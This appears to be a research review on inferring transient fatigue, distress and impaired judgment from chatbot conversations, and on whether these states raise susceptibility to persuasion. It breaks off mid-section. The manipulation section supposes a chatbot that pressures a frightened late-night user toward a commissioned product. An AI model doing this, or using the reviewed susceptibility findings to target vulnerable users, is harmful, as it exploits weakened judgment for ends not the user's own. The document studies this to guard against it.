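# Detecting passing fatigue, distress and impaired judgment from conversation

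## What is a transient vulnerable state, and what would it mean to detect one?

A transient vulnerable state is a condition lasting minutes, hours or days in which a person may judge less well than usual and may be easier to influence. Sleepiness, distress and intoxication are the standard examples. Research on these states comes from psychology, sleep research, clinical screening, consumer protection and affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with recognising emotion. These states matter for chatbots because people write to them at all hours, often alone, and because a chatbot can change its manner from one message to the next.

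A person who received bad news some hours ago asks a chatbot at 3 a.m. whether to move their savings. They may be exhausted, frightened, drunk or some mixture of these. They may also be a nurse midway through a night shift who has been meaning to ask for weeks. To detect the person's state, the chatbot would have to infer it from their words, the hour, and perhaps their typing rhythm or a record of earlier conversations. Deciding how to respond is a separate problem, and a system that identifies the state correctly can still do harm by responding badly.

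### Fatigue, distress and impaired judgment

Fatigue has the most careful definitions, largely because researchers were dissatisfied with one another's terms. In *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue*, Skau, Sundberg and Kuhn (2021) counted six names for the drop in mental performance after a period of activity, and proposed thirteen definitions. They define state fatigue as a momentary feeling of needing rest, or of a mismatch between effort and performance. Fatigability is a measured decline in performance over the time spent on a task. People can feel fatigued without performing worse, and can presumably perform worse without noticing it.

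*Development and validation of the tiredness identification index* (Reeve, Sheaves and colleagues, 2026) divides tiredness into sleepiness (a propensity to fall asleep) and fatigue (a feeling of exhaustion). Someone lying awake after bad news may feel exhausted but not at all sleepy. Studies also define "sleepiness" differently. According to *How to Design a Relevant Corpus for Sleepiness Detection Through Voice?*, some use the word for a feeling and others blend it with vigilance or cognitive performance.

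Distress is a looser term, and researchers often define it by what they measure. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, a trial of well-timed prompts to seek support, tracked it as negative affect (unpleasant feeling in general), stress, loneliness and rumination.

The law of England and Wales offers a useful reference point for impaired judgment. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity in a matter if, at the time in question, a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make a decision about it. Under section 3, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it for at least a short while, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision. The test applies to one decision at one time, so the Act's official notes allow for capacity that fluctuates,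 or that a person has for one matter and lacks for another. The notes also rule out judging capacity by age, appearance or unjustified assumptions about a person's behaviour. Section 1 forbids treating people as unable to decide merely because they make an unwise decision.

This threshold for impairment is high, and many people who would worry an onlooker at 3 a.m. would probably not meet it. A lower threshold is more useful for a conversation with a chatbot. Under it, a person's judgment is impaired when they are noticeably worse than usual at understanding, retaining or weighing information relevant to the decision.

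Fatigue, distress and impaired judgment can each occur alone. A warehouse worker at the end of a double shift badly wants to sleep, but he is cheerful and can still explain exactly what the bank charges for early withdrawal. A well-rested woman who learned that afternoon of her brother's death is in tears, yet she lists the costs of moving her money without a mistake. A wedding guest who has drunk five glasses of champagne feels wonderful and wide awake, but cannot keep two interest rates in mind long enough to compare them. These people need different responses, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as "in no state to decide". Telling the bereaved woman to wait until she can think straight would insult her, and repeating the two rates to the wedding guest would not help.

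All these conditions differ from traits, which are lasting characteristics that vary between people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* describes personality traits as patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving that stay consistent over time and across situations, and personality states as the same content over shorter durations. Age and lasting illness belong with the traits. Fatigue can be a trait or a state. A person with multiple sclerosis may have high trait fatigue, a general tendency over months, and still feel quite fresh this morning. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* (Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris, 2023) draws on a model of relapse in which stable background factors determine who is vulnerable and fluctuating factors determine when. Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers,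 likewise holds that people move in and out of vulnerability and may be vulnerable in some kinds of transaction but not others. A detector that flags every elderly user is detecting age rather than a passing state, and would flag the same people even when they were at their best.

The word "vulnerable" also implies that a person in the state is more susceptible to influence, meaning that a given attempt at influence changes what they believe or do more than it otherwise would. This is a hypothesis, because susceptibility is separate from the state itself, and a given state might not affect it.

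### Why a pattern across people can mislead about one person

The claim that typing errors go with sleepiness could describe either a within-person or a between-person association. A within-person association links changes in a signal to changes in a state in the same person over time. A between-person association links people's average signals to their average states. The two can have opposite signs, as these invented figures show.

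| | Ana: sleepiness (0–10) | Ana: errors per 100 words | Ben: sleepiness (0–10) | Ben: errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Day 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Ana and Ben each make one more error for every extra point of sleepiness. But on average, Ben is five points sleepier than Ana and makes five fewer errors. Ana might type fast with her thumbs, while Ben might be a proofreader whose new baby keeps him awake. A detector fitted to their averages would estimate sleepiness as nine minus the number of errors. It would score Ana at 3 on her most alert day and at 1 on her sleepiest, the reverse of her true scores.

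This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate it with coffee. Drinking coffee could make everyone more neurotic, yet heavy coffee drinkers could still be less neurotic than other people, because relaxed people worry less about what coffee does to their health and so drink more of it. The textbook example, which is closer to typing, is speed and accuracy. Faster people tend to be more accurate, but anyone makes more mistakes when they hurry.

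A pattern across people is sure to hold for each person only if the process is ergodic. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) gives the two conditions for this: every individual follows the same statistical model, and the statistical properties of the process stay constant over time. Ana and Ben break the first condition, since the same error count goes with different sleepiness in each. If Ana switched on autocorrect, her data alone would break the second.

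To use the within-person pattern, a system needs the person's earlier messages as a baseline. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time at 3 a.m. has none, so the system has to rely on patterns across people or ask the user directly.

### From a state to an effect

Five links lie between a person's condition and whatever good or harm comes of detecting it. Each can fail on its own.

| Link | In the savings example | One way it can fail |
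|---|---|---|
| State | Fear and lack of sleep weaken the person's judgment | The person is a night-shift nurse with a clear head |
| Signal | The weakened judgment shows in the words or the typing | The person composes a short, calm, well-spelt message |
| Inference | The detector estimates the state from the signal | The detector takes a second-language writer's mistakes for drunkenness |
| System's action | The chatbot changes its reply | The chatbot uses the opening to sell an investment |
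| Effect on the user | The person decides more safely | The person feels patronised and moves the money through another site |

If each link held nine times in ten, and the failures were independent, the whole chain would hold about 59 times in 100.

Health researchers already build similar systems, called just-in-time adaptive interventions. These are programmes, usually on a phone, that vary the support they offer as the user's condition changes. *GamblingLess: In-The-Moment*, designed by Dowling and colleagues, asks users at three semi-random times a day about their cravings, their confidence and what they expect from gambling. If a user reports a vulnerable moment and is available, a decision rule selects a suitable exercise to offer them. The short-term aim is to prevent the next gambling episode. The app relies on answers from people who installed it for this purpose. A chatbot that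 infers a user's state from conversation relies on a guess instead, and the user may never have agreed to be assessed.

### Scoring the detector

Here, a detector is any procedure that estimates a user's state from conversational signals. Researchers score a detector by comparing its estimates with the ground truth, which is their measure of the user's real state. In a group of 100 people, for example, 20 might really be in the state.

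| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people in the state whom the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not in the state whom it leaves alone, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in the state, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. Positive predictive value matters most when a chatbot is about to act on a flag, and here one flag in three is wrong. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, whereas predictive values change with how common the condition is, so the rarer the state, the larger the share of flags that are false. Overall accuracy can make a detector look better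 than it is. This one is right about 88 people in 100, but a detector that never flagged anybody would be right about 80.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging a person. A lower threshold catches more of the 20 and wrongly flags more of the 80. AUC ("area under the curve") summarises performance without fixing a threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* interprets it as the probability that a randomly drawn person with the condition scores higher than a randomly drawn person without it. The table gives 1,600 such pairs (20 × 80), so if the person in the state scored higher in 1,360 of them, the AUC would be 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

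Each of those pairs consists of two different people, like Ana and Ben, so a detector can get a high AUC by recognising which people are habitually sleepy. A more telling test for the person at 3 a.m. would compare one person's bad moments with the same person's good ones.

### Three kinds of ground truth

Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing who has the condition and who doesn't. Medical researchers traditionally called the measure that decides this a gold standard. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* uses the term "reference standard" instead, because the validity of so-called gold standards is open to doubt. There is considerable doubt about the validity of standards for passing states.

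The simplest approach is to ask the person, since nobody else has access to the feeling itself. In experience sampling, researchers do this several times a day during ordinary life. But Park, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, list reasons why self-reports can be inaccurate: people conceal their emotions, are not fully aware of them, or struggle to put them into words. Impaired judgment adds another difficulty, because people may need the same judgment to notice that it is failing, and so may report that they are fine.

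Outside raters, whether people or language models, can label the text instead. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish these third-party labels from the first-party labels that writers give their own text. They point out that third-party labeling assumes a reader can identify a writer's private state from the text. But writers often leave out explicit cues and express the same feeling in different ways, and raters' own backgrounds affect how they read. Context matters too, so Park and colleagues collected separate labels from a speaker's conversation partner and from outside observers. Raters capture how somebody comes across, and a detector trained on their labels learns to reproduce those impressions. Both will miss a person who regains their composure before typing.

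The third option is to produce the state in a laboratory by keeping volunteers awake, giving them alcohol or showing them a sad film, and then to label everyone by the treatment they received. This lets researchers control the cause and timing, but it assumes that everybody responds to the same treatment in the same way. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a paper on research into facial expressions, rejects that assumption. Volunteers watching a film clip also don't face real losses, such as losing their savings, and Park and colleagues note that laboratory emotions tend to be intense, prototypical ones that are rare in daily life.

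Researchers sometimes combine methods. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025), for example, pairs self-reports with the type of stress that the experimenters induced. But the combined labels still measure different things. The person at 3 a.m. might report feeling all right, a friend reading the message might see panic, and a sleep tracker might show 21 hours awake, and all three could be right. None of them tests judgment, which would require checking whether the person can explain what is likely to happen if they move the money and if they leave it where it is. Park and colleagues even allow that emotions may have no ground truth at all. A claim that a detector is right nine times in ten is therefore incomplete without the label used to score it.

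### Manipulation, and a guarantee against it

Suppose the detector is right that a person is frightened and thinking badly. If the chatbot then warns that only tonight's rate will save them, and its operator earns a commission on the product, most people would call that manipulation, though explaining why is harder. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sets out four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change the person's behaviour, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm.

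Two of the axes, covertness and intent, need care. Covertness is a good sign of manipulation but not essential to it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of guilt trips, which can be entirely open and still manipulative. Intent is difficult because it is unclear what, if anything, a machine intends. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent based on the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or relying instead on foreseeable effects, much as negligence law does. Under the foreseeable-effects approach, an operator who could foresee that urgent sales messages sent at 3 a.m. would reach frightened people could not use the software's lack of intent as a defence.

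In a workable definition, a system manipulates users when it steers what they believe or do by getting around their judgment, or exploiting its weakness, to serve an end that is not their own. Secrecy and harm strengthen the case for calling it manipulation. Telling the person the two interest rates and the withdrawal penalty also influences them, but through their judgment.

A guarantee against manipulation is a stated limit on how often a system causes a defined harm, together with the assumptions under which the limit holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a framework with three components for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The safety specification states the property the system should have, for example that the chatbot pressures a user with impaired judgment into a financial decision in at most one conversation in 10,000. The world model describes the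 relevant part of reality, here how often such users appear, how their state shows in their messages and how they respond to what the chatbot writes. The verifier provides assurance, through a formal proof or a probabilistic bound, that the system meets the specification relative to that model.

The world model doesn't have to be complete, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of its relevant parts, which include the detector's error rates. If the developers estimated those rates from volunteers in a daytime laboratory, the figure of one in 10,000 could be mathematically correct and still offer very little protection to the person asking about their savings at 3 a.m.

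## Do tiredness, distress and impaired judgment make people easier to influence?

Whether people are easier to influence when they are tired, upset or drunk depends on the state and on what the influencer wants them to do. A guarantee against manipulation needs an estimate of how users respond to pressure in these states. Experimenters test this by putting some volunteers into the state, leaving others out of it, and trying to influence both groups in the same way. They assign volunteers at random so that habitual differences between people tend to even out across the groups, which guards against the confusion that Ana and Ben illustrate.

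### Sleep loss

In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key on a lab computer because doing so could destroy data. About a week after the first session, half of the students slept for eight hours in the lab and half stayed up all night under supervision. In the morning, every student read a summary of their visits that falsely said they had pressed the key. The researchers asked each student to type their name to confirm it.

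After one request, 8 of the 44 rested students (18%) signed, compared with 22 of the 44 sleepless students (50%). The sleepless students were therefore 2.75 times as likely to sign. The odds ratio was 4.5 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8), which is larger because odds are the number of signers divided by the number of refusers, not by all students. Those who refused were immediately asked again, which raised the totals to 39% of the rested students and 68% of the sleepless ones.

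A sleepless night had a larger effect on students who had given more intuitive but wrong answers to three puzzles of the bat-and-ball type at the first session, although the estimate is imprecise. Students who rated their sleepiness at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale had 4.5 times the odds of signing. That comparison pools the two groups, so it partly repeats the finding that the sleepless students signed more often.

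Participants in this experiment did not know what signing would lead to, and they did not have to describe the supposed offence in detail. Frenda and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A person deciding about their savings has more to lose and might resist more.

The signatures also don't show what the students believed. The review *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024) distinguishes compliant confessions, which people make to escape the situation, from internalised ones, which they come to believe. People who only went along with a suggestion can disown it once they recover, but those who believe it have no reason to.

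Mark Blagrove's experiments are relevant to this distinction. They use the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, a standard test in forensic psychology. The tester reads out a short story and asks questions about it, some of which assume things that didn't happen in the story. The "yield" score counts how often the person accepts a false premise. The tester then tells the person they have made mistakes and asks all the questions again, and the "shift" score counts how many answers change.

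Blagrove, Cole-Morgan and Lambe (1994), in *Interrogative suggestibility*, found that sleep-deprived volunteers gave in to leading questions no more than rested ones, but changed their answers significantly more after the criticism. They attribute this to sleep loss making performance more variable. If so, some of the changed answers came from a hazy memory of the story rather than a wish to please the tester.

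A later experiment found a broader effect. Blagrove and Akehurst (2000), in *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory*, compared 48 people who had gone 29 to 50 hours without sleep with 45 controls. The sleepless group was more suggestible and stayed confident in answers suggested by the questions, so Blagrove and Akehurst concluded that these participants had internalised the suggestions. Yet the same people underestimated how well they had done on logic problems, so a general sense of being "not at my best" would not have protected them from false memories.

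Shorter sleep loss can also make false memories more likely. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) tested 58 young adults after one night without sleep. They also tested young adults and 54 adolescents after a week with only five hours in bed each night. In both age groups, people short of sleep were more likely to include misleading information in what they remembered. *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details* reports more false memories when people were already sleep-deprived when they witnessed the event, but no significant effect when they had witnessed it before the sleepless night. If that pattern carries over to conversation, a sleep-deprived user would be more open to a false account of what the chatbot said ten minutes ago than of something they heard before losing sleep.

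Advice is closer to what people seek from a chatbot. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate flight distances between European cities. Forty-six had been awake for 24 hours. After each estimate, the students saw another person's answer and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the revision divided by the initial gap between the student's estimate and the adviser's. A student who guesses 1,000 km, reads 1,400 km and settles on 1,100 km gives the advice a weight of 25%.

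The sleepless students gave advice an average weight of 43%, compared with 34% for the rested students. Each student had two advisers, one ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd.

| Adviser | Adviser's average error | Weight from rested students | Weight from sleepless students | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th | 16% | 47% | 53% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Ranked 52nd | 55% | 22% | 34% | 0.78 |

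The effect size d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so sleep loss had a nearly large effect on how much students followed the poor adviser and no clear effect on how much they followed the good one. The sleep-deprived students still trusted the better adviser more, but by a smaller margin.

Being more open to influence can help a tired person whose adviser is honest and competent. The sleepless students' first guesses were off by 52% on average, compared with 46% for the rested students, although that difference was not quite significant. The sleepless students also gained more accuracy from the good adviser than the rested students did. Even the poor adviser's answers improved the estimates a little, probably because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

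Tired people do not become more compliant in every respect. In *Sleep and interrogation*, Krizan, Miller and Meissner (2021) had volunteers cut their sleep to about 4.6 hours a night for two nights, while a control group slept 6.9 hours. All then described an illegal act from their past to an interviewer. Among the 118 people in the analysis, the short sleepers gave 7% less information (d = 0.32). The evidence is shaky because the reported interval for this effect size includes zero, but a reduction would make sense if fatigue makes people avoid effort. Signing a prepared statement is quick and ends the matter, while recalling dates and places takes work. Similarly, an exhausted user might accept a chatbot's ready-made financial plan but ignore its request to look up the withdrawal penalty.

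Krizan and Curran call the experimental evidence on confessions preliminary and say that researchers have yet to establish how tired a person must be for fatigue to have an effect. Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole* describes benchmarks that Krizan, Curran and the law professor Richard Leo have since proposed for courts. The lowest level of impairment starts at 24 hours awake, or two nights with four hours of sleep each. The volunteers who disclosed less information had slept only slightly more than that. At about this level of fatigue, one experiment found that people cooperated less with a questioner, and another found many more false admissions after a full night awake.

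Field cases are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. Krizan and Curran cite an analysis of proven false confessions in which the interrogations averaged 16 hours. They also describe the case of Danial Williams, an American sailor who falsely confessed to murder between 5 and 6 a.m., after 11 hours of questioning. An interrogation that long brings isolation, fear and repeated accusation as well as fatigue, and researchers cannot separate their effects using these cases.

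### Self-control fatigue and the ego-depletion dispute

People can also be worn out without missing sleep, for instance after a day of difficult decisions. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" for this kind of fatigue. They proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the usual experiment, half the volunteers begin with a task that requires self-control and half with an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that also requires self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

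Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) applied the theory to persuasion in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*. People often resist a message by counterarguing, which means thinking of contrary facts and using them against it. The researchers reasoned that counterarguing takes the same kind of active control as restraining an impulse, so earlier exertion should weaken it. In their experiment, volunteers who had first done a depleting task were less resistant to a policy they would normally oppose, mainly when the arguments for it were poor.

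Being persuaded does not always change what people do. In *When attitudes and habits don’t correspond*, Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood report three studies, with 98, 104 and 137 participants, that used a depletion task before a persuasive message. Depleted participants agreed with the message more, but were no more likely to change their behaviour. Similarly, the person with the savings might like the sound of an investment more when depleted, but be no more likely to transfer the money.

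All of these results depend on the depletion task actually depleting self-control, which is now in serious doubt. An early meta-analysis of 198 comparisons estimated the effect of depletion at d = 0.62. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) recounts that a later analysis found signs that small studies with positive results were over-represented. After correction for this, the effect was close to zero. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that one correction method reversed the sign of the effect.

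Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues then organised an experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, following a plan registered in advance. Volunteers did an easy or a difficult version of a task that involved picking out the letter "e" in words, then responded as fast as they could in a test with conflicting cues. The difference between the groups was trivial and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

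Defenders of the theory blamed the first task. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that people in the original version formed a habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it. The replication's task had complicated rules but no habit to break, so it may not have demanded much self-control. This reasonable objection led to a further test. Vohs and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, recruited 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and used two procedures designed to fit the theory better. The effect was d = 0.06 and not significant. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also found no evidence of depletion in data from Many Labs 3, another large replication project.

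Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, reply that even the second multi-laboratory test does not show whether ego depletion exists. Their position is hard to refute, since anyone can attribute a null result to a first task that was too mild. But it gives little reason to rely on the persuasion experiments, which also used brief laboratory tasks. If such a task does not reliably weaken self-control, it is unclear why it would weaken resistance to a message.

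The replications did not measure persuasion, so they did not directly refute Wheeler and colleagues. They also don't cast doubt on the ordinary observation that people tire over a day's work. But they remove the main reason for expecting a few minutes of mental effort to make someone noticeably easier to persuade. Some researchers still explain confessions by depletion. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, for example, describes self-regulation as relying on a finite pool of resources that sustained effort can exhaust. A chatbot developer would be unwise to rely on that theory and treat a long conversation as proof of weakened resistance.

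### Why a tired person may be harder to persuade

Dual-process accounts of persuasion can explain Wheeler and colleagues' finding about poor arguments without assuming a reservoir of willpower. They hold that people examine a message's arguments when they are able and motivated to think, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or their own mood. Anything that interferes with thinking therefore reduces the influence of the arguments themselves, whether good or bad.

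In the classic demonstration (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976, *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*), students listened to a message while keeping track of an X that flashed on a screen. More frequent flashes made it harder to think about the message. Distracted students agreed more than attentive ones when the arguments were weak, because they thought of fewer objections, and less when the arguments were strong, because they missed much of what was convincing.

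The two effects can cancel out, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 alert readers accept a weak argument for moving their savings and 60 of 100 accept a strong one, while among tired readers the figures are 35 and 45. Tiredness then raises acceptance of the weak argument by 15 people and lowers acceptance of the strong one by the same number. An experimenter who used both arguments equally often and looked only at the average would find 40% agreement in each group, and might conclude that tiredness has no effect.

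Häusser and colleagues' results partly fit this account. Their sleepless students distinguished less sharply between a good and a poor adviser, and followed the poor one more. They did not follow the good one less, although the distraction experiment might lead one to expect that. The two experiments are not directly equivalent, because an adviser's rank is a simple cue that takes no effort to use, while judging the strength of an argument does take effort.

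For a chatbot, this means that tiredness can make a user more susceptible to some messages and less susceptible to others. A flimsy sales pitch may work better at 3 a.m. than at noon, while a careful explanation of the withdrawal penalty works worse. In some experiments, giving distracted people more time to think restored the influence of argument quality. This supports letting a tired user return to the question later, although the distracted people needed only minutes and a tired user may need a night's sleep.

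### Alcohol

Krizan, Curran and Leo compare how well people function after 24 hours awake with how well they function at a blood alcohol level above the legal limit for driving. In experiments on witnesses, the link between alcohol and suggestibility is not straightforward.

*The effects of alcohol and co-witness information on memory reports* is a field study in which drinkers acted as mock witnesses and encountered false details from a supposed fellow witness. The more intoxicated they were, the less complete and accurate their accounts were. But intoxication was not associated with how much of the false information they repeated, although earlier field studies by van Oorsouw and colleagues had found an association. More intoxicated participants were also less confident in their answers and said "I don't know" more often, which suggests some awareness of their own limits. Blagrove and Akehurst's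 sleep-deprived volunteers, by contrast, felt sure of the suggestions they had accepted.

Alcohol can even reduce suggestibility. In *Alcohol-induced retrograde facilitation renders witnesses of crime less suggestible to misinformation*, Gawrylowicz, Ridley and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers a film of a crime and then gave two-thirds of them alcohol. Half of these drinkers did not expect alcohol, which helps to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of believing oneself drunk. The drinkers were less influenced by misleading information about the film. Alcohol impairs the storage of new memories but can protect those formed just before drinking, so the false details may have interfered less with the memory of the film.

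These studies concern drunk people's memory of a crime, which is different from their resistance to a sales pitch. Findings about witnesses also may not carry over to suspects, who have an interest in withholding information. Police interviews with suspects come closer to testing compliance. According to *Police–suspect interactions and confession rates*, confession rates in low-stakes cases vary with suspects' use of alcohol and drugs. But drunk suspects may also differ from sober ones in what they did and in how strong the evidence against them is, so intoxication may not explain the variation.

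The wedding guest might also choose the wrong account with no persuasion at all, and that mistake would be no evidence of greater susceptibility.

### Stress, anxiety and low mood

"Distress" covers several emotions, which can have opposite effects on how readily people take advice. Häusser and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which researchers induced a mood before people received advice on an unrelated task. Anxiety made people take more advice, apparently by lowering their self-esteem. Gratitude also made them take more, while anger made them take less. A detector that reported only "negative emotion" would not distinguish an anxious user, who may be too ready to follow the chatbot, from an angry one, who may reject good advice.

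Sadness may have a different effect, making people more sensitive to the quality of an argument. In *Mood and Persuasion* (1990), Bless, Bohner and colleagues put students in a good or bad mood and played them a message with strong or weak arguments. Students in a bad mood found the strong arguments more persuasive than the weak ones, whereas students in a good mood responded to both about equally. One explanation is that people take a low mood as a sign that something is wrong and think more carefully. This suggests that a cheerful person may be easier to persuade with a poor argument than someone who is mildly sad. However, mild sadness in a laboratory is very different from grief or panic, so these results don't show that severe distress improves anyone's thinking.

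Emotion did not appear to explain the false confessions in Frenda and colleagues' experiment. The sleepless students reported less positive and less negative feeling than the rested ones, so they were flat rather than upset. Students who signed a confession did not differ significantly in mood from those who refused. Outside the laboratory, the effects of tiredness and emotion are harder to separate because sleep loss tends to increase both anxiety and frustration, as Krizan and Curran note. If frustration works like anger, the two feelings would push a person's response to advice in opposite directions.

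Acute stress may also make people give in just to end it. Krizan and Curran describe suspects who confess for immediate relief and discount the long-term consequences. A chatbot user can leave more easily, by closing the window, but a user who fears losing their savings will still be afraid afterwards. An offer to fix everything tonight promises relief from that fear.

### What an experiment with a chatbot would need

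The influence in these experiments came from interviewers, printed statements, recorded messages and other people's estimates. Unlike most of these, a chatbot can answer each objection as the user raises it. This might help a tired person follow a good argument, or lead them to accept a bad one despite questioning it.

A direct test of susceptibility would have to vary both the user's state and whether the chatbot tries to persuade them. Tired people might rate a risky investment more highly than rested people even before anyone recommends it. Each group therefore needs a control conversation on a neutral subject, so that susceptibility can be measured as the difference between ratings after persuasion and ratings after the control. The chatbot should argue for the same conclusion with strong arguments for some users and weak ones for others. Otherwise the experiment would miss a reversal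 between strong and weak arguments like the one Petty, Wells and Brock found. Testing the same people on good and bad days would show whether a person's susceptibility changes with their state.

Such an experiment must be large. For example, persuasion might move rested users by 10 points on a 100-point scale and tired users by 15, with a standard deviation of 25 points in individual answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need roughly 780 people in each of four separate groups (rested or tired, persuaded or not), or about 3,100 in all. Testing both strong and weak arguments would require more people. The sleep experiments described above had between 88 and 143 participants where the numbers are known, enough to detect only large effects.

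The measured outcomes should include a choice with real but modest stakes, since Itzchakov and colleagues found that attitudes could change without a change in behaviour. A follow-up after a night's sleep would show whether users still endorse their choice. The experimenter should also record users' messages and typing, because a detector cannot act on a state that raises susceptibility but leaves no trace in the conversation.

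### The evidence by state

| State | Kind of influence | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night without sleep | Request to sign a false admission | More compliance | Moderate: a large effect in one experiment with 88 students and low stakes |
| Sleep loss, up to about two days | Leading questions and criticism | More changed answers after criticism; mixed results for leading questions alone | Moderate: two experiments that agree in part |
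| One night without sleep, or a week of short nights | False details about an event | More acceptance, at least when sleep loss precedes the event | Moderate: several experiments |
| One night without sleep | Advice on factual estimates | More weight on advice, mainly from a poor adviser | Moderate: one controlled experiment with 96 students |
| Two short nights | Request for detailed information | Slightly less disclosure | Weak: one experiment with an uncertain effect |
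| Brief exertion of self-control | Persuasive message | More agreement, mainly with poor arguments; no matching change in behaviour | Weak: small studies that rely on a disputed effect |
| Distraction | Persuasive message | More agreement with weak arguments, less with strong ones | Moderate for distraction; indirect for tiredness |
| Alcohol | False details about an event | More, unchanged or less acceptance, depending on the study and on when people drank | Mixed |
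| Anxiety | Advice | More weight on advice | Limited: laboratory moods |
| Anger | Advice | Less weight on advice | Limited: laboratory moods |
| Mild sadness | Persuasive message | More sensitivity to the quality of arguments | Limited: does not extend to severe distress |

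## What do a person's words reveal about how they feel at that moment?

A person's words carry some information about their mood, but common automatic measures miss much of it. The most useful evidence comes from studies that collect text and reported feelings from the same people many times. In two such studies, counts of emotion words did not track people's feelings, while human judges tracked them at least partly.

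### Three ways to turn a message into numbers

Suppose the person with the savings types, "Great, another letter from the bank. I'm fine, I just can't sleep. Should I move all my savings out tonight?" Most readers would sense worry in this message. A computer needs a procedure to estimate the feeling from the words.

The simplest method uses a dictionary, here meaning a list of words sorted into categories. Psychologists mostly use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words in categories such as positive emotion, anger or family. A dictionary that lists "great" and "fine" as positive would score the message as 10% positive and 0% negative, which makes the writer look cheerful. Some dictionaries give words different weights, so that "furious" counts for more than "annoyed". Others adjust for neighbouring words, so that "hardly annoyed"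 counts for less than "very annoyed". Neither refinement would detect the sarcasm in "great".

A topic model groups words that tend to occur together in a large collection of texts, without preset categories or any information about how the writers felt. One group might contain "bank", "savings" and "letter". To score a message on that group, the program multiplies each word's weight in the group by the word's share of the message and adds up the results. If the weights were 0.8 for "bank", 0.8 for "savings" and 0.4 for "letter", a 20-word message that used each word once would score (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 20 = 0.10. This score identifies money as a subject, but researchers still have to compare scores with people's reports of how they feel to learn whether people who write about money feel worse than usual.

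An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a text. The widely used model RoBERTa-base produces 768 of them. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so the message's list might be close to that of "Wonderful, the bank has written again" and far from that of "Great party on the river bank", even though the second sentence shares the words "great" and "bank" with the message. No single number stands for distress, so researchers have to collect texts from people who also reported their feelings, then fit a formula that predicts the reports from the numbers. Embeddings can pick up tone that a word list misses, but the formula may not work for people unlike those who supplied the texts.

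### Testing word counts against reported mood

*The Language of Well-Being* (Sun et al., 2020) tested whether LIWC scores track a person's feelings through the day. Students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, they also reported how much positive and negative emotion they had felt during a particular hour. Research assistants transcribed the speech, and the researchers matched each report with the speech recorded in the three hours around it. This gave 1,579 observations, averaging 177 words each, from 185 students. The main analysis compared each student's language and feelings with that student's own averages.

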